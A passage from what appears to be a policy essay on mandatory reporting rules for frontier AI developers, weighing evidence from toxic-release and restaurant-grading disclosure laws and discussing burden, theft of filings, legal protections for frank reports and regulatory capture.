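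There is some evidence that publication contributed. The economist James Hamilton found that listed companies in the inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in market value on the day the first figures came out in 1989. Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen later found that the 40 companies whose share prices had fallen the most went on to cut their emissions more than others in their industries. This is good evidence that publicity can affect conduct, because investors seem to have learned something new and managers seem to have responded.

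But part of the reported fall may not be real. Factories have to report a chemical only if they use more than a set amount, and Lori Bennear estimated that up to 40 per cent of the reported decline in Massachusetts could have come from factories dropping below that level. Scott de Marchi and Hamilton compared companies' figures with air monitor readings and found that the readings did not always match large reported reductions. AI reporting has the same two weaknesses, since companies can stay just below a compute threshold and supply their own numbers.

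In their 2007 book *Full Disclosure*, Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil compared a range of transparency laws and concluded that disclosure works only when readers can use the information in a decision they already make, and when the company notices their reaction and has a reason to respond. One of their best examples was Los Angeles, where restaurants have had to display a hygiene grade since 1998. Diners see the grade at the door, when they are choosing where to eat. An early study found that hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by 20 per cent, but in 2019 Daniel Ho and colleagues showed that the result did not hold up with better data. A large salmonella outbreak had hit southern California before the grades were introduced, which made the later figures look better by comparison.

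In *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014), Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argue that mandatory disclosure usually fails because most people don't read it, can't understand it, or don't want to make the decision it is meant to help with. When disclosure fails, lawmakers often require more of it, which leaves people with even less time for each document.

They mainly criticize information meant for ordinary people, such as loan terms and privacy policies. A 100-page safety framework would fail for the same reasons if legislators expected chatbot users to read it. Insurers, large customers and academic biologists are more promising readers, because they are paid to read such documents and can put pressure on a developer. But they still need comparable figures. If a hospital learns that Larkmoor's model completed 38 of 60 virology tasks, it can't do much with the number unless other developers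 use the same test.

Companies also control much of what they publish. Khan points out that under OpenAI's proposed framework, the developer would write the report and decide what to redact, and the annual audit would not check the redactions. She suggests filing an unredacted copy with the regulator so that someone can check that the report is complete. This seems a sensible compromise, as long as someone at the regulator compares the two versions.

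Without a reporting rule, incidents tend to become public when a journalist finds them. OpenAI publicly discussed what it called the "wiki incident" only after Reuters had reported it, according to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*. The company said the industry had no clear standard for reporting unintended behaviour by AI. Governments can also be selective about what they disclose. Australia published the recommendations of its rapid review but not the findings, so outsiders can't judge whether the proposed rules fit what went wrong.

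### Writing the report

A company may change its plans before anyone outside reads its report. In 1988, before the first toxic-release figures were public, the chief executive of the chemical company Monsanto, who had seen the totals it was about to report, promised to cut its toxic air emissions by 90 per cent. It is impossible to tell how much he was responding to the numbers themselves and how much to fear of the headlines.

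Reporting probably changes a company most when a question requires someone to look for information. An engineer at Larkmoor has to search the logs to complete the field for near misses. Somebody also has to count the people who can copy the weights, and the head of research may then ask why there are 41.

A required report can also bring bad news to people senior enough to deal with it. Kwon told the Australian hearing that staff had seen the Medicare breach as a technical matter and wanted to contact their technical counterparts, which helps explain the email to a public inbox. If a form had needed an executive's signature within three days, the company would have had to decide whom to tell. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* quotes him as saying the company had learned that "it is better to inform, even with partial information".

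Of the four ways to change conduct, this one costs the least and has the weakest evidence. A company can learn something alarming while writing the report and still carry on as before. OpenAI's review shows that searching records can turn up serious problems. But the review was voluntary and followed the publicity over Hugging Face, so it doesn't show that a filing duty would make companies search as thoroughly.

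### Objections to reporting

Companies usually complain first about the burden, and Khan warns that audits and evaluations could act as a "tollbooth" for a start-up trying to reach the frontier. This objection is not very convincing for filings alone. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 69 million chip-hours, or nearly $140 million at $2 an hour, so even a newcomer training at that scale can afford $66,000 for reports. If that official estimate were ten times too low, as banks say theirs is, the reports would still cost less than half a per cent of the run. The objection is stronger against a duty to search every old log, because a 90-day search at OpenAI's rate would cost $45 million. A law could limit that cost by requiring companies to search only the logs of agents that could reach the internet, or a random sample of the rest.

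Theft is harder to dismiss because it has happened to other regulators. In 2016 hackers broke into the SEC's filing system and stole earnings reports before publication, and the SEC later alleged that traders had made more than $4 million from them. In January 2024 an intruder got into a system where the US cybersecurity agency CISA kept chemical plants' assessments of their own weak points, though CISA found no evidence that anyone had taken the data. The best protection is to collect less. Larkmoor could file its virology scores and keep the transcripts on its own premises, where a cleared official could read them. This would slow review, and the company would have to promise not to alter the transcripts. It could prove that it hadn't by filing a digital fingerprint of each one.

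Companies may also write vaguely because they fear a frank report will become evidence against them. In the United States a company can't refuse to hand over records on the ground that they incriminate it, but its lawyers can still make sure a report contains as little as possible. The Australian review recommended exploring protections like the country's existing "Limited Use" rules for those who report incidents and near misses. Under those rules, when a company tells the cyber agencies about an attack, regulators generally can't use that information to take action against the company.

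One model is aviation, where NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines, collects pilots' reports of their own mistakes and removes the names. A pilot who reports an accidental violation within 10 days usually avoids a penalty. Anonymity would be harder with a dozen AI developers, since a few technical details could identify the company. A workable rule might protect only the report, so prosecutors couldn't quote Larkmoor's account of its near miss in court but could still demand the server logs and build a case from them.

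False assurance is easier to fix. The front of a US share prospectus must state that the SEC has not approved the shares or judged whether the document is accurate. An AI authority could require similar wording wherever a company mentions its filings, and could send receipts that distinguish "logged" from "reviewed". Larkmoor would then find it harder to impress a customer by mentioning that it had told the government about its virology tests. Legislators could still assume that officials were dealing with the problem, unless the authority also told them how many filings it had not yet read.

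The reviewers may also come to see things as the companies do. Khan is concerned about the influence of former colleagues and future employers, and also about who writes the standards. Under OpenAI's proposal, the testing centre would develop its methods with the companies it measures, and she thinks a body that keeps revising its own standards is always open to influence from whoever knows the most about the technology. She recommends ordinary administrative procedure as a partial remedy, in which the agency publishes a proposed change, invites comments from everyone and gives reasons for its decision. That would at least put Larkmoor's arguments on paper, where a university biologist could answer them. It would do less about the private conversations in which an official decides that a filing is good enough, so someone from outside the office should periodically reread a sample of its closed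 files.
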